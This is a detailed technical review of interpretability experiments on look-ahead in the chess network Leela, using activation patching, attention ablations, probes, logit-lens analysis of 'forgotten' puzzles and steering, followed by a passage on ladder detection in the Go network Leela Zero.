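The evidence supports the account of L12H12 well only when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. In the 17% of puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares, zeroing the other 4,095 attention weights does more damage than zeroing the single link, which reverses the usual result. Jenner and colleagues point out that this baseline removes many more weights than the main test. But the baseline also has a larger effect in these puzzles than over the whole dataset, which is true of none of their other ablations. They suggest that L12H12 may play a different role in these puzzles, and a less important one, since patching the whole head also has a much smaller effect.

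Another experiment tested whether the head sends its information to the 2nd move's target, the opponent's square, rather than to the 1st move's target. Cutting the link from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd's had an even smaller effect than cutting the link to the 1st's.

Cruz patched the heads separately for each type of three-move line, and also cut individual links in L12H12:

| Set | Where the moves land | Heads that matter when patched | Link from 3rd to 1st target in L12H12 |
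|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the 3rd move lands elsewhere | L12H12, with an effect of 0.73, the highest in any three-move set | Important |
| 123 | On three different squares | None strongly | Less important |
| 122 | The 3rd move captures the piece that made the reply | None strongly | No direct role |
| 111 | All on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 | Not applicable, as both targets are the same square |

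The order of the first three rows matches the square-by-square results, in which the 3rd move's target square mattered most in set 112 and least in set 122. In set 123, however, patching that square has an effect, but patching any single head has no strong effect. The information may travel through many heads that each contribute a little, or through several that can replace one another. Nobody has yet traced the route for these lines. The roles of L11H10 and L11H13 are also unclear, because cutting individual links in them had little effect in the longer lines where Cruz tried it.

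Cruz then divided set 112 into lines with and without a checkmate. In both groups L12H12 mainly carried information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st, but the link mattered more in lines that end in mate. He takes this as a sign that the network has mechanisms specific to checkmate. (Other heads, such as L12H17, seem to matter more in longer lines without a mate, and L12H12 also serves 5th and 7th moves.)

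A simpler possibility is that a sacrifice leading to mate often has no other merit, while one that wins back material may have merits the network can still detect after the link is cut. The link would then appear less important in lines without a mate, even if it carried just as much information there.

The concentration on mates also weakens the argument against heuristics. Mating patterns around a trapped king are among the easiest things in chess to learn by recognition, and people study them that way. So the clearest evidence for the backward link comes from lines where pattern recognition is also a fairly plausible explanation. The piece-movement experiment, by contrast, excluded all mates on the 3rd move. Jenner and colleagues don't report whether the puzzles strongly affected by one ablation are also affected by the other, which would show whether the two mechanisms work together.

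### A probe with the same form as the attention score

The interventions show that the network uses information on h4 and moves some of it to g6, but not what that information is. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to identify the 3rd move from the network's activations. They gave it the same form as L12H12, reasoning that if the head can find the 3rd move's target by comparing a query with a key, a similar probe should too.

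Let $t_1$ and $t_3$ be the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and $h_y$ the vector on square $y$ after some layer. The probability that the probe gives to square $y$ is

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\big((U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1})+c\big).$$

The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ correspond to $W_K$ and $W_Q$, and $c$ is a learned bias. The probe is *bilinear*, meaning its score is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is fixed. Each matrix turns 768 numbers into 32, the same size as a query or key in Leela, so together they have about 49,000 parameters. A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, then predicts the source square of the 3rd move from that move's predicted target square.

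The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose with depth and peaked at 92 ± 1% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15 ± 2% on a copy of the network with random weights. The paper's abstract gives the 92% for the whole best move, but the results section gives it for the target square. Changing the training settings or the number 32 made almost no difference.

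The probe's accuracy cannot be compared directly with the 29.8% for L12H12. The probe picks one square out of 64 given the 1st move's target, whereas the attention entry had to be the largest of the head's 4,096. A fairer comparison would use the share of puzzles in which h4 gets the largest of g6's 64 weights. That share is at least 29.8%, but the paper doesn't report it.

#### What the random network controls for

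A random guess would be right about 1.6% of the time. The probe on the random network does better because even random layers pass on some information about the board, and because the probe also receives the 1st move's target, taken from the network's final output. This baseline shows that the probe can't compute the 3rd move itself from these inputs.

The probe's accuracy does not show that the trained network represents the 3rd move *as a later move*. Training also teaches the network features of the current position, such as which squares would allow a check or which pieces lack a defender. The 3rd move's target square often has such a feature, so a probe could learn to identify the square from that. A better control would train the same probe on the weak model, which has learned some chess but fails these puzzles. If the probe did nearly as well there, ordinary features of the position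 would be enough to explain its accuracy. If it did much worse, the information would be specific to a network that solves the puzzles.

#### What the probe adds to patching

A probe has the opposite weakness to patching, since it may find information that the network never uses. In the interview with Filan, the lead author called the probing result very suggestive but hard to interpret on its own, and said the interventions are more robust but less obviously about look-ahead.

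The interventions on squares and heads did not use the probe. An intervention on the information that the probe reads would connect the two. The lead author said that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often damages the network's play, but that arbitrary changes can do similar damage, so the effect is not specific to that direction. A more convincing experiment would edit the activations so that the probe reads a different 3rd move, and check whether the network switches to a 1st move that prepares it. He said the team had no results of that kind.

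## Longer lines and alternative lines

The 3rd move comes only two moves after the one the network is choosing. Combinations in chess are often longer, and a player may have to choose between two of them. Cruz applied the same tests to the 5th and 7th moves of longer puzzles, and then to positions where the network divides its probability between two first moves.

### The 5th move

For five-move lines, Cruz reused the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues, sorted them by which target squares recur, and left out sets with too few puzzles (about 50 was the minimum). Patching the 5th move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct 1st move in most of these sets, but the size of the effect varies widely. Three sets that all begin with the pattern 112 cover the range:

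| Set | Last three moves | What happens at the end of the line | Effect of patching the 5th move's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11223 | AAC | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player's next move lands elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | ABC | The opponent replies on another square, and the player moves to a third | Moderate |
| 11233 | ACC | The opponent replies on another square, and the player captures there | Weak |

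In these three-letter patterns, A is the target square of the line's 3rd move and C is the target square of its 5th, both made by the player. The earlier example of type 11223 had a knight sacrifice on g6, a rook sacrifice on h8 and then a queen check on h3. Its last three moves land on h8, h8 and h3, which gives AAC. If the king could step aside instead of taking the rook, and the queen then gave check on a fourth square, the line would belong to 11234. If the opponent replied by moving a piece to a third square and the player captured it there, the line would belong to 11233.

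The three-move sets show the same order, with 112 strongest and 122 weakest. Two more groups of five-move sets (11112, 11123, 11122 and 12334, 12345, 12344) also follow it. Cruz infers that the network may process the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves with similar mechanisms.

As with the three-move lines, the ranking of the sets could also come from the chess itself. In an AAC line, move C usually justifies the sacrifice, while in an ACC line the first move may still look reasonable without the final capture. The ranking therefore fits a shared mechanism, but it would also appear if a separate mechanism handled each depth.

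Cruz formed the hypothesis from the same plots that support it, so it still needs a test on new puzzles. The small puzzle sets add to the uncertainty. If effects vary between puzzles as much as they seem to for the 3rd move, with a standard deviation between 2.2 and 3, the average over 50 puzzles has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4. Two sets of that size could easily differ by half a unit by chance.

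The five-move lines are also less forced than the three-move ones. Jenner and colleagues required an obvious reply only at the 2nd move, so the opponent may have several reasonable 4th moves. A smaller effect at the 5th move could reflect this uncertainty as well as the move's greater distance.

### The 7th move

The 7th move is the player's fourth, after three replies by the opponent. Cruz tested it on the separate set of about 2,200 puzzles with the looser filter, which required the network to give at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves but set no condition on the 5th or 7th. In some of these puzzles, the network might therefore miss the 7th move even when given the position immediately before it.

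Patching the 7th move's target has a small effect in most sets. In set 1123456, where only the first two moves share a square, Cruz calls the effect non-negligible but relatively small. Probes on the same set become less accurate with each later move, and for the 7th they are only slightly more accurate than probes on a randomly initialised network. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is probably near the limit of what the network can look ahead to.

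Both pieces of evidence are weak. Patching almost any square disturbs the output a little. For three-move lines, Jenner and colleagues found that the largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55. A small effect at the 7th move's target is therefore weak evidence of look-ahead unless it exceeds the effect at comparable squares, such as others near the enemy king. A probe that barely beats the random network may be reading general features of the position. These results are consistent with look-ahead to the 7th move, but the evidence is much weaker than for the 3rd.

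The AAC/ABC/ACC order is also less clear at this depth. The ACC sets still show the smallest effects, but AAC and ABC are about equal, and Cruz says the order holds only between sets that begin the same way.

Other exceptions concern the earlier moves of long lines. Patching the 3rd move's target has about the same effect in 12223, 12334 and 11223, although the first three moves of these sets follow three different patterns. All three sets end in AAC, so the 5th move may be decisive, which would make the 3rd move's pattern matter less. In seven-move lines, patching the 5th move's target has about the same effect in 1123345 as in 1123456, although the pattern of moves 3 to 5 (ACC in the first set, ABC in the second) predicts a smaller effect in the first.

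### Which heads carry the information

Cruz also cut single attention entries to find which heads connect the later target squares to the earlier ones. L12H12, the head that often links the 3rd move's target to the 1st's, also in 11223 carries information from the 5th move's target to both the 1st and the 3rd. Its link from the 5th to the 1st matters less in 11234, and in 11233 it mostly carries information from the 3rd to the 1st. In three of the seven-move sets, it has a small role in carrying information from the 7th to the 1st.

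Cruz describes L12H12 as insensitive to time, meaning that it responds to the pattern AAC whether that pattern covers moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. If this is right, the network has not learned a separate rule for each depth. But the head could do the same job without distinguishing a 3rd move from a 5th. If earlier layers marked any square where a decisive follow-up would land, a head that copied information from marked squares to the 1st move's target would show the same behaviour. The activations probably contain some information about order, since separate probes can pick out the 3rd and 5th moves in the same positions, but the head need not use it.

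Several sets don't fit. In 12334, the last three moves form AAC, so L12H12 should mainly carry information from the 5th move's target, but it mainly carries information from the 3rd move's target. Patching the 5th move's target square still has a larger effect in 12334 than in 12345 or 12344, as the pattern predicts, so the information on that square must reach the 1st move by some other route in 12334. In 12344, the head seems to do something else entirely, and in 1112345 and 1234567, it connects squares that Cruz could not identify.

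Two other heads seem to do related work:

- **L12H17** carries information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st. Cruz gives its pattern as AABCD with C and D different, and finds it more important than L12H12 when the 5th move returns to the 1st move's square, as in 11231.
- **L13H3** does the same, to a lesser extent, in lines of the form AABCD where B equals C or C equals D. Sets 11223 and 11233 are examples.

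The rule for L12H17 conflicts with some of Cruz's results. He lists 11222 and 12223 among the sets that respond strongly to patching this head and hardly at all to patching L12H12, but neither set has the form AABCD with C and D different. With 360 heads and dozens of possible patterns, some rules will fit by chance, so they need to be checked on puzzles that were not used to form them.

The heads may also work in sequence. In 11223, L12H12 brings information from the 5th move's target to the 3rd move's target, and L13H3, one layer later, could then take it to the 1st move's target. This would resemble working backward through the line one turn at a time. Cruz reports no test of this, but an experimenter could cut the two links separately and then together. If L13H3 only passed on what L12H12 had delivered, cutting its link would have little additional effect once the first link was cut.

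### Probes read the opponent's moves, but patching barely detects them

Patching the target of a distinct 4th move, like patching that of the 2nd, has no significant direct effect in any of Cruz's sets, even though probes can read the targets of both players' moves. The 4th move is more informative than the 2nd because the board alone reveals less of the answer. In set 12345, where all five moves land on different squares, the probes predict the 4th move less accurately than the player's 5th, although the 5th comes later and should depend on it. One explanation is that the same 5th move works against several replies, so the network could represent the player's follow-up clearly without clearly representing any one reply. The dataset also makes this result more likely, because each of the player's moves is the only good one, while nothing forces the opponent's 4th move.

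Cruz suggests that the network uses information about the opponent's moves in a less direct way that patching misses. Several more specific explanations could account for the mismatch, including those already given for the 2nd move: the reply is obvious, hiding it does not make the 1st move look worse, or the corruption leaves it unchanged. Three others are possible:

- **The network does not use the information.** A probe can read a fact that has no influence on the output.
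- **Other squares hold the same information.** A forced capture follows from where the pieces stand, so later layers could recover it after a patch removed it from one square.
- **Positive and negative effects cancel.** Hiding a strong defence should make the 1st move look better, while hiding a reply that walks into a mate could make it look worse. The average over a set could be near zero even if the effects in single puzzles were large.

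The last possibility is easy to check by averaging the absolute value of each puzzle's effect and comparing the result with the same average for other squares.

A stronger test would give the opponent a new defence. In the running example, a black bishop on d2 can block the mate by moving to h6 after the rook reaches h4. The experimenter would use the position with this bishop as the corrupted one and copy only the vector on h6 into the clean run. The square h6 is empty in both positions, so the patch would not import a piece. If the network represents the block on the bishop's target square, the probability of the knight sacrifice should fall. If it does not, that would be evidence against such a representation, at least on that square.

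### Positions with two candidate lines

Jenner and colleagues left open whether the network compares lines. Cruz claims in the abstract of the journal version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, that it considers several move sequences and not just one. The evidence comes from positions with a main line A and an alternative line B, which had to meet these conditions:

- The principal variation has exactly three moves and does not end in checkmate.
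- The network gives each of two first moves at least 30%, and one of them is the correct move.
- After either first move, the network gives one reply at least 70%, and after that reply it gives one 3rd move at least 70%.
- The 1st and 3rd moves of the two lines land on four different squares, and the replies land on different squares from the 3rd moves.
- The weak model finds the puzzle hard, with a limit of 5%, and the opponent's reply obvious, with a minimum of 70%.
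- At least one corrupted position suits both lines.

Filtering left 609 of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, or about one in 6,700. Cruz excluded checkmates because the network seems to process them differently even when the mating line is not its first choice.

He describes the two first moves as about equally good. But Lichess puzzles have only one move that keeps the player's advantage, so the two are generally close only in the network's estimate. Even the network's probabilities for the two moves differ by a non-negligible amount in half to two thirds of the puzzles.

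The corrupted position must weaken both lines equally. If it weakened only line B, the network would rank line A higher in the corrupted run, and a patch could make A more likely simply by transferring that bias. Cruz therefore applied the corruption rules to the first move of each line. Both moves stay legal but become much less likely, so the network ranks some other move first in the corrupted position.

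#### What the patches changed

Cruz then patched each square as before and measured how much the log odds of each first move fell. A negative effect for line A means the patch made A's first move *more* likely.

Patching the target of the first move in either line, A or B, consistently made the other line's first move more likely. Patching the target of either line's third move often had the same effect. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers the longer-term consequences of alternative moves.

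Cruz shows results for four subsets, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. These contain 267 of the 609 puzzles, and two of them fall below the minimum of 50 that he used elsewhere. He plots the effects as curves but gives no numerical averages. He says the effects cover a smaller range than in the single-line experiments, largely because the network's probability is spread over two lines. They seem most pronounced in subsets where L12H12 responds strongly.

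#### Comparison or competition for probability

The policy head's softmax makes the move probabilities sum to one, so if a patch on line B lowers B's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged, every other move becomes more likely. A's probability can therefore rise without the network comparing the two lines.

Let $p_B$ be the probability of B's first move before the patch, and $r$ the combined probability of all moves other than A and B. If the patch lowers B's logit by $\delta$ and leaves the other logits alone, the log odds of A rise by

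$$\ln\frac{p_B+r}{p_B\,e^{-\delta}+r}.$$

Suppose A and B start at 45% each and the patch lowers B's logit by 1.5:

| | Move A | Move B | All other moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| After the patch | 69% | 15% | 15% |

A's log odds rise by about 1.01, which would appear as an effect of −1.01 even though A's own logit has not moved.

For B's first move, this competition is built into the design. After the last layer, a patch on the target square of B's first move can change only the logits of moves to or from that square, so A's logit cannot change unless A's piece starts there. In any network with this policy head, A's probability would therefore rise whenever the patch lowers B's, whether or not the network looks ahead.

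The result for B's 3rd move is more informative, because no part of the policy head connects the square where that move would land to B's first move. Information on that square must therefore affect the score of at least one of the first moves through earlier layers. The simplest explanation is that the network uses this information in scoring B, and similarly uses information on the square of A's 3rd move in scoring A. This extends the single-line results to two candidates in one forward pass, but does not show that either line affects the other's score before the softmax.

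Two other findings fit separate scoring. In these positions, Cruz found that L12H12 carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square within each line, and found no significant flow between lines. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports "parallel reasoning behavior" in Leela and says this is consistent with the policy head's design, which scores each move separately.

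Cruz did see links between lines in a few positions where two different first moves both lead to mate. He constructed these by hand because he found none among the Lichess puzzles. In these positions, L12H12 also connected the 3rd move's target in one line to the 1st move's target in the other. This could be part of a comparison, or the head could simply respond to every square where a mate is possible, and the examples are too few to tell which.

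Whether separate scoring counts as search depends on where the comparison has to happen. A simple search program could also score each first move by what follows it and pick the highest. If Leela's scores come from looking ahead along each line, the softmax would complete a minimal version of that procedure. The stronger claim that the layers compare the lines before producing the scores needs evidence that line B affects line A's logit. The training target, which Sandmann and colleagues describe as normalised visit counts, doesn't require such a comparison. A larger share for one move always means less for the rest, and a softmax over separate scores can produce the same trade-off.

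The two explanations predict different results for the ratio of A's probability to that of a third move C, since

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_C}=\ell_A-\ell_C,$$

which does not depend on B's logit. In the example above, the ratio of A to all other moves is 4.5 before and after the patch. If patching B's 3rd-move square left such ratios unchanged for several choices of C, competition under the softmax would explain the whole rise in A. If A gained on the other moves as well, something in the network would have to connect the two lines. The patched runs that Cruz already made produce all the probabilities needed for this check.

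#### An unpublished test on the value head

In the interview with Filan, the 2024 paper's lead author described a test that avoids competition between moves by measuring the network's evaluation of the position instead of its move probabilities. His team set up a few puzzles with two first moves that each begin a mating sequence. The evaluation stayed high when they intervened on one of the moves, but intervening on both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects. He compared this to a logical "or" or a maximum, since either move is enough to win.

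A search program computes such a maximum, because a position is as good as its best move. But simply adding the routes' contributions can produce a similar pattern when the effect is measured in probability. Suppose the log odds of a win are −2 without either route and each route adds 4. The win probability is then 99.8% with both routes, 88% with one, and 12% with neither. Removing one route lowers the win probability by about 12 points, and removing the other as well lowers it by about 76 more, although each removal lowers the log odds by 4.

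The lead author said the team tried this only briefly, in a few puzzles, and found no easy way to collect many more. A larger experiment that measured log odds could distinguish a maximum from a sum, because under a maximum, losing one of two equally good routes would leave the log odds of a win almost unchanged.

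## Look-ahead in positions where the network plays the wrong move

The patching results so far come from puzzles the network solves, so they don't explain why it fails others. Its look-ahead might break down in those puzzles, or it might work as usual and be outweighed by something else. To find out, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles where the correct move ranks first at some earlier layer but the network plays a different move.

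### Reading a move from every layer

They found these puzzles with the *logit lens*, a technique that sends the vectors from an earlier layer straight to the output stage, as if they came from the last layer. In chess, this gives a probability for every legal move at every layer. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork?* applies the same technique to another chess network, Maia 3.

Leela's design complicates this. In many transformers, normalisation (rescaling a vector to a standard size) affects only what each layer reads, so an experimenter can skip the remaining layers. Leela normalises the residual stream itself, twice per layer:

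$$h'=\mathrm{LN}\big(c\,h+\mathrm{Attn}(h)\big),\qquad h_{\text{next}}=\mathrm{LN}\big(c\,h'+\mathrm{FFN}(h')\big).$$

Here LN is the normalisation, Attn and FFN are the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward network, and $c$ is a constant of about 2.34. The policy head normally receives vectors that have gone through all of these normalisations, so Sandmann and colleagues keep the later normalisations but set the later attention and feed-forward outputs to zero. They also drop the later layers' constant terms. Keeping the normalisations' constant terms changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

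One could instead train a decoder for each layer to predict the network's final output. But this training would penalise the disagreements between middle layers and the output that this study needs to detect.

A logit-lens reading gives the move the network would choose if all later layers contributed nothing. It doesn't show that the network had settled on that move at that depth. The readings are still meaningful, since players that use them to choose moves get stronger with depth. But the ranking of moves has little correlation with the final ranking until about layer 12, so the readings don't converge gradually on the final choice.

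### Forgotten puzzles

A *forgotten puzzle* is one whose correct first move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the output. The abstract of *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), the first version of the same study, reports such discarded solutions but mentions no tests of look-ahead. The 2026 revision reports tests of look-ahead on 8,648 forgotten puzzles, with 23,601 solved puzzles for comparison.

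Both sets went through the weak-model filter, with Cruz's thresholds (5% and 70%). As in the original filter, the full network also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%.

Sacrifices occur in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and 45.6% end in checkmate. The correct first move is usually a check (76.9%) or a capture (77.9%), but the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases.

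In the study's main example, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. The network instead retreats the queen to c8, a move the chess engine Stockfish rates as losing.

| Layer | Queen takes on f1 (correct) | Queen to c8 (the network's choice) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

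The correct move already leads after layer 0, which is too early for the network to have calculated several moves ahead. Four different queen captures share 98% of the probability there, so the lead probably comes from a simple preference for captures. The definition of a forgotten puzzle requires only that the correct move ranks first at some layer, and a crude heuristic can put it there, so the early lead is not evidence of look-ahead.

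In language models, the correct move can also gain probability from layer to layer without becoming the preferred one. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) found this pattern in two models on 20 puzzles.

### The look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles

Patching can still test for look-ahead in these positions because the network assigns the correct move some probability, with a median of 15.9%. If some of that probability comes from look-ahead, disrupting the look-ahead should lower it further.

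| | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Puzzles left for patching squares | 5,597 | 12,080 |
| Median probability of the correct move | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Correct move ranks first at layer 13 | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| Best probe accuracy for the 3rd move | 79% | 90% |

Patching squares gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with the main effect shifting from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's after layer 11. For lines longer than three moves, the 3rd-move curve plots the largest effect among the target squares of the 3rd and all later moves, so it doesn't isolate the 3rd move.

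Cutting the attention entry in L12H12 from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, cutting this one entry had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries together. The many sacrifices in these puzzles probably contribute to this effect, because L12H12 matters most in lines where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Two of the heads that Cruz identified, L12H17 and L13H3, behaved similarly, while L11H10 and L11H13 had no visible effect.

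Probes could still decode the 3rd move, though less accurately. The drop may be partly due to harder puzzles rather than weaker look-ahead, since probes on a randomly initialised network also did worse on the forgotten set. The researchers gave the probes the target square of the correct 1st move, because the network's own move would have led to a different line.

#### A large effect on a move the network does not play

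In the queen-capture example, cutting the L12H12 link lowers the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, a drop of 1.79 in log odds.

This effect is large by the standards of the earlier experiments, but the network ranks another move above the queen capture whether or not the link is intact. Information passing through the link contributes to the capture's score, but other parts of the computation outweigh it.

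The same distinction applies to puzzles the network solves. A patching effect shows that a computation contributes to a move's score, but not that it decides the move. To test that, an experimenter also has to check whether patching changes the network's first choice.

#### Does look-ahead produce the earlier lead?

Sandmann and colleagues ran such a check at layer 13, the last layer before the output. They first selected puzzles that seemed to show look-ahead, meaning that patching the 3rd move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares. Of the forgotten puzzles they patched, 85.9% met this threshold. It is fairly easy to meet because most squares have little to do with the combination.

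In 2,068 of these puzzles, the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. The researchers then cut attention entries and counted how often it lost first place:

| Entries cut | Correct move loses first place |
|---|---|
| The link from the 3rd to the 1st target in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Only the largest other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The same link in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
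| The largest other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

The results for both heads show that L13H3 partly backs up L12H12, so testing one link at a time underestimates their combined effect. The results are also much better evidence than the logit lens alone that look-ahead helps put the correct move ahead of the others.

In more than half of the puzzles, however, the correct move kept its lead after both cuts. The information may have reached the 1st move's target by other routes, as Sandmann and colleagues suggest, or heuristics such as the preference for captures may have been enough to keep the correct move ahead. The lead was also often narrow (the correct move's median probability was 39%), so a moderate change could remove it.

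### A late preference for safe play

The correct move in forgotten puzzles usually drops out of first place at the end of the network. It ranks first in 43.7% of these puzzles at layer 13, and in 63.4% after the final layer's attention heads. The last feed-forward network then moves it out of first place in all of that 63.4%.

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the late layers favour safe play over attacks and sacrifices. To measure this, they used hand-written scoring terms from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, such as the safety of a player's king. For a term $t$, let $\Delta t_m$ be the change in its score that move $m$ causes. If layer $\ell$ gives the move a probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, the layer's preference is the expected change

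$$\Delta t_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta t_m.$$

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent and attacked its king. From about layer 11, the network increasingly preferred moves that protected its own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

This shift occurs at the right depth, but that alone doesn't show that it causes the errors. The researchers tested whether it does by *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the network runs. For each term and layer, they calculated the direction that most increases the final preference for that term, averaged over ordinary game positions. They then added this vector to the activations at all 64 squares or subtracted it from them.

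The best setting gave less weight to the opponent's threats by subtracting a vector at layer 13 that was half as long as the average activation there. In a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4% on the puzzles not used to choose the strength. It also recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the general set.

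#### Controls and lost puzzles

To check whether any disturbance of this size would help, the researchers steered with 50 random directions, tuning the strength in the same way. Three of the four safety-related terms did substantially better than the random directions at every layer, while the term for the safety of the network's own king helped only in the last layers. This control applies to the share of general puzzles solved, not to the 71.7%. A natural comparison for that figure is to skip the final layer and play the move that leads at layer 13, which recovers 43.7% of forgotten puzzles but loses 23.3% of the solved ones.

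Steering does far less harm. With the best setting, the network solved 519 puzzles in the general set that it had missed before, and missed 129 (about 1.5%) of those it had solved before. These losses show that a cautious move is sometimes correct even in puzzles, which tend to reward bold moves.

The main alternative explanation is that steering simply makes the network more aggressive. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a general push towards such moves would solve many of these puzzles even without look-ahead. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles in which the correct move had not led at any layer, so it cannot have worked there by restoring an earlier lead.

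Sandmann and colleagues partly address this objection. They measured how well each Stockfish term distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidates. Terms that do this better also tend to steer better, but the correlation is moderate (0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles at layer 13). Three of the four safety-related terms steered clearly better than this relationship predicts.

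Steering at layer 2 also recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these puzzles, the correct move's probability changed little in the middle layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log odds arose in the final layer. This suggests that steering mainly weakens the final layer's effect. Cutting the L12H12 link while steering would test this further. If the recovered solutions depend on look-ahead, many should disappear.

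### Is the network doing what its training rewarded?

Leela's policy network learned to imitate a search, so if that search preferred the quiet moves, the network would be right to play them by the standard of its training. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every puzzle with the settings used to generate the training data.

On forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, and that move was the most visited in 99.4% of the puzzles, so the training target would have rewarded the solution. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the probabilities read from layer 13 were closer to this target than the network's actual output. This was true of only 7.3% of solved puzzles, so the final layer usually improves the output. The researchers suggest that the final layer's bias toward safe moves suits most training positions and carries over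 to rare ones where it is wrong.

#### Has the network already solved the puzzle?

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". The value head's estimates are a reason for caution about the first half of this claim. The value head receives the same final vectors as the policy head, yet in forgotten puzzles it gives the player an average win probability of only 21.6%. The average rises to 75.6% after the correct move is played on the board. In the forced-mate example, the win probability rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

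The researchers explain that the value head learned to predict how games end under Leela's own play, so a win that the policy rarely finds adds little to its estimate. In support, they average the evaluations after each legal move, weighted by the policy's probability for that move, and get a win probability of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. Even so, the low estimate means that neither output indicates a won position. The patching results support the narrower claim that information about the later moves is present and raises the correct move's score.

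### Limits of the study

Sandmann and colleagues ran the causal tests on only one network. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but did not repeat the patching or steering there. They also can't tell whether the problem depends on normalising the residual stream itself, because every Leela network does this.

The Stockfish terms do not show precisely how the network implements its preference for safety. They are proxies chosen by people, and they measure only the difference between the positions before and after one move. The network may use a notion of risk that these terms only partly capture.

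## Tests of planning in Go and Sokoban networks

The patching results so far come from versions of one chess network. Related tests on Go and Sokoban networks differ because the game and the architecture determine what an experimenter can change. In Go, one distant stone can reverse the value of a long forced sequence, so it is easy to build pairs of positions that differ only by that stone. Sokoban has no opponent, and the Sokoban network studied keeps a memory from one move to the next. Researchers have tried to read a whole plan from that memory and to overwrite it with another plan.

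### A long chase decided by one stone

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

In a *ladder*, the attacker leaves the defender's group with one liberty. The defender extends onto that point, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats in a diagonal zigzag until the chase reaches the edge of the board, where the attacker captures the whole group. If another of the defender's stones, called a *ladder breaker*, is already on the path, the group can connect to it and escape. A ladder can run for dozens of moves, so a stone on the far side of the board can determine whether the attacker's next move is good.

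The 2023 Go study that borrowed path patching from work on GPT-2 small used ladders to examine Leela Zero, an open-source replication of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Many Go programs compute ladders with separate code, but Leela Zero receives only the recent stone positions and whose turn it is, so any judgement about a ladder must come from the network. As in the chess studies, the researcher removed the search and tested the policy network alone.

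The researcher generated 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair show the start of the same ladder, but one has a single breaker on its path. Black is the attacker and moves next. The locations of the ladder and the breaker varied, and the number of ladder stones already on the board took one of two values. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one (both calculated from the average log probability).

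The board without the breaker is the clean position, and the board with it is the corrupted one. The study reports each patching effect as a share of the gap in log probability between the two boards, so a patch that lowers the log probability as much as the breaker does scores 100%.

#### One channel out of 256

The unit of patching also differs from the chess experiments. Leela Zero is a convolutional network with 40 layers of 256 *channels*. A channel is a 19 × 19 array with one number per intersection. The researcher patched one channel across the whole board, which tests one kind of information at every location at once, whereas the chess researchers patched everything stored on one square.

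Patching channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 reproduced 79.9% of the gap, enough to lower the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel, 244, reproduced 15.7%. The patch on channel 118 replaces 1,805 numbers, or about 0.05% of the 3.7 million in the outputs of all 40 layers.

Although a very small part of the network carries most of the judgement, a much larger part computes it. The researcher looked for the components that produce the signal in channel 118 and found 154 combinations of channel and layer, all in the first four layers, which together reproduced only 31.5% of the gap. The use of the signal in later layers is also spread across many components, and the study does not trace a complete route from the breaker to the chosen move.

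#### Reading the ladder or recognising a pattern

A human player can read a ladder by imagining the moves in order until the chase reaches the edge of the board or a breaker. Most of the evidence from Leela Zero fits a simpler process, in which the network detects a defending stone on the relevant diagonal.

The researcher moved one black stone so the board no longer contained a ladder. The policy changed completely, but channel 118 looked almost the same. The channel therefore does not record the outcome of a chase. Later layers must combine its output with information about whether a ladder has started.

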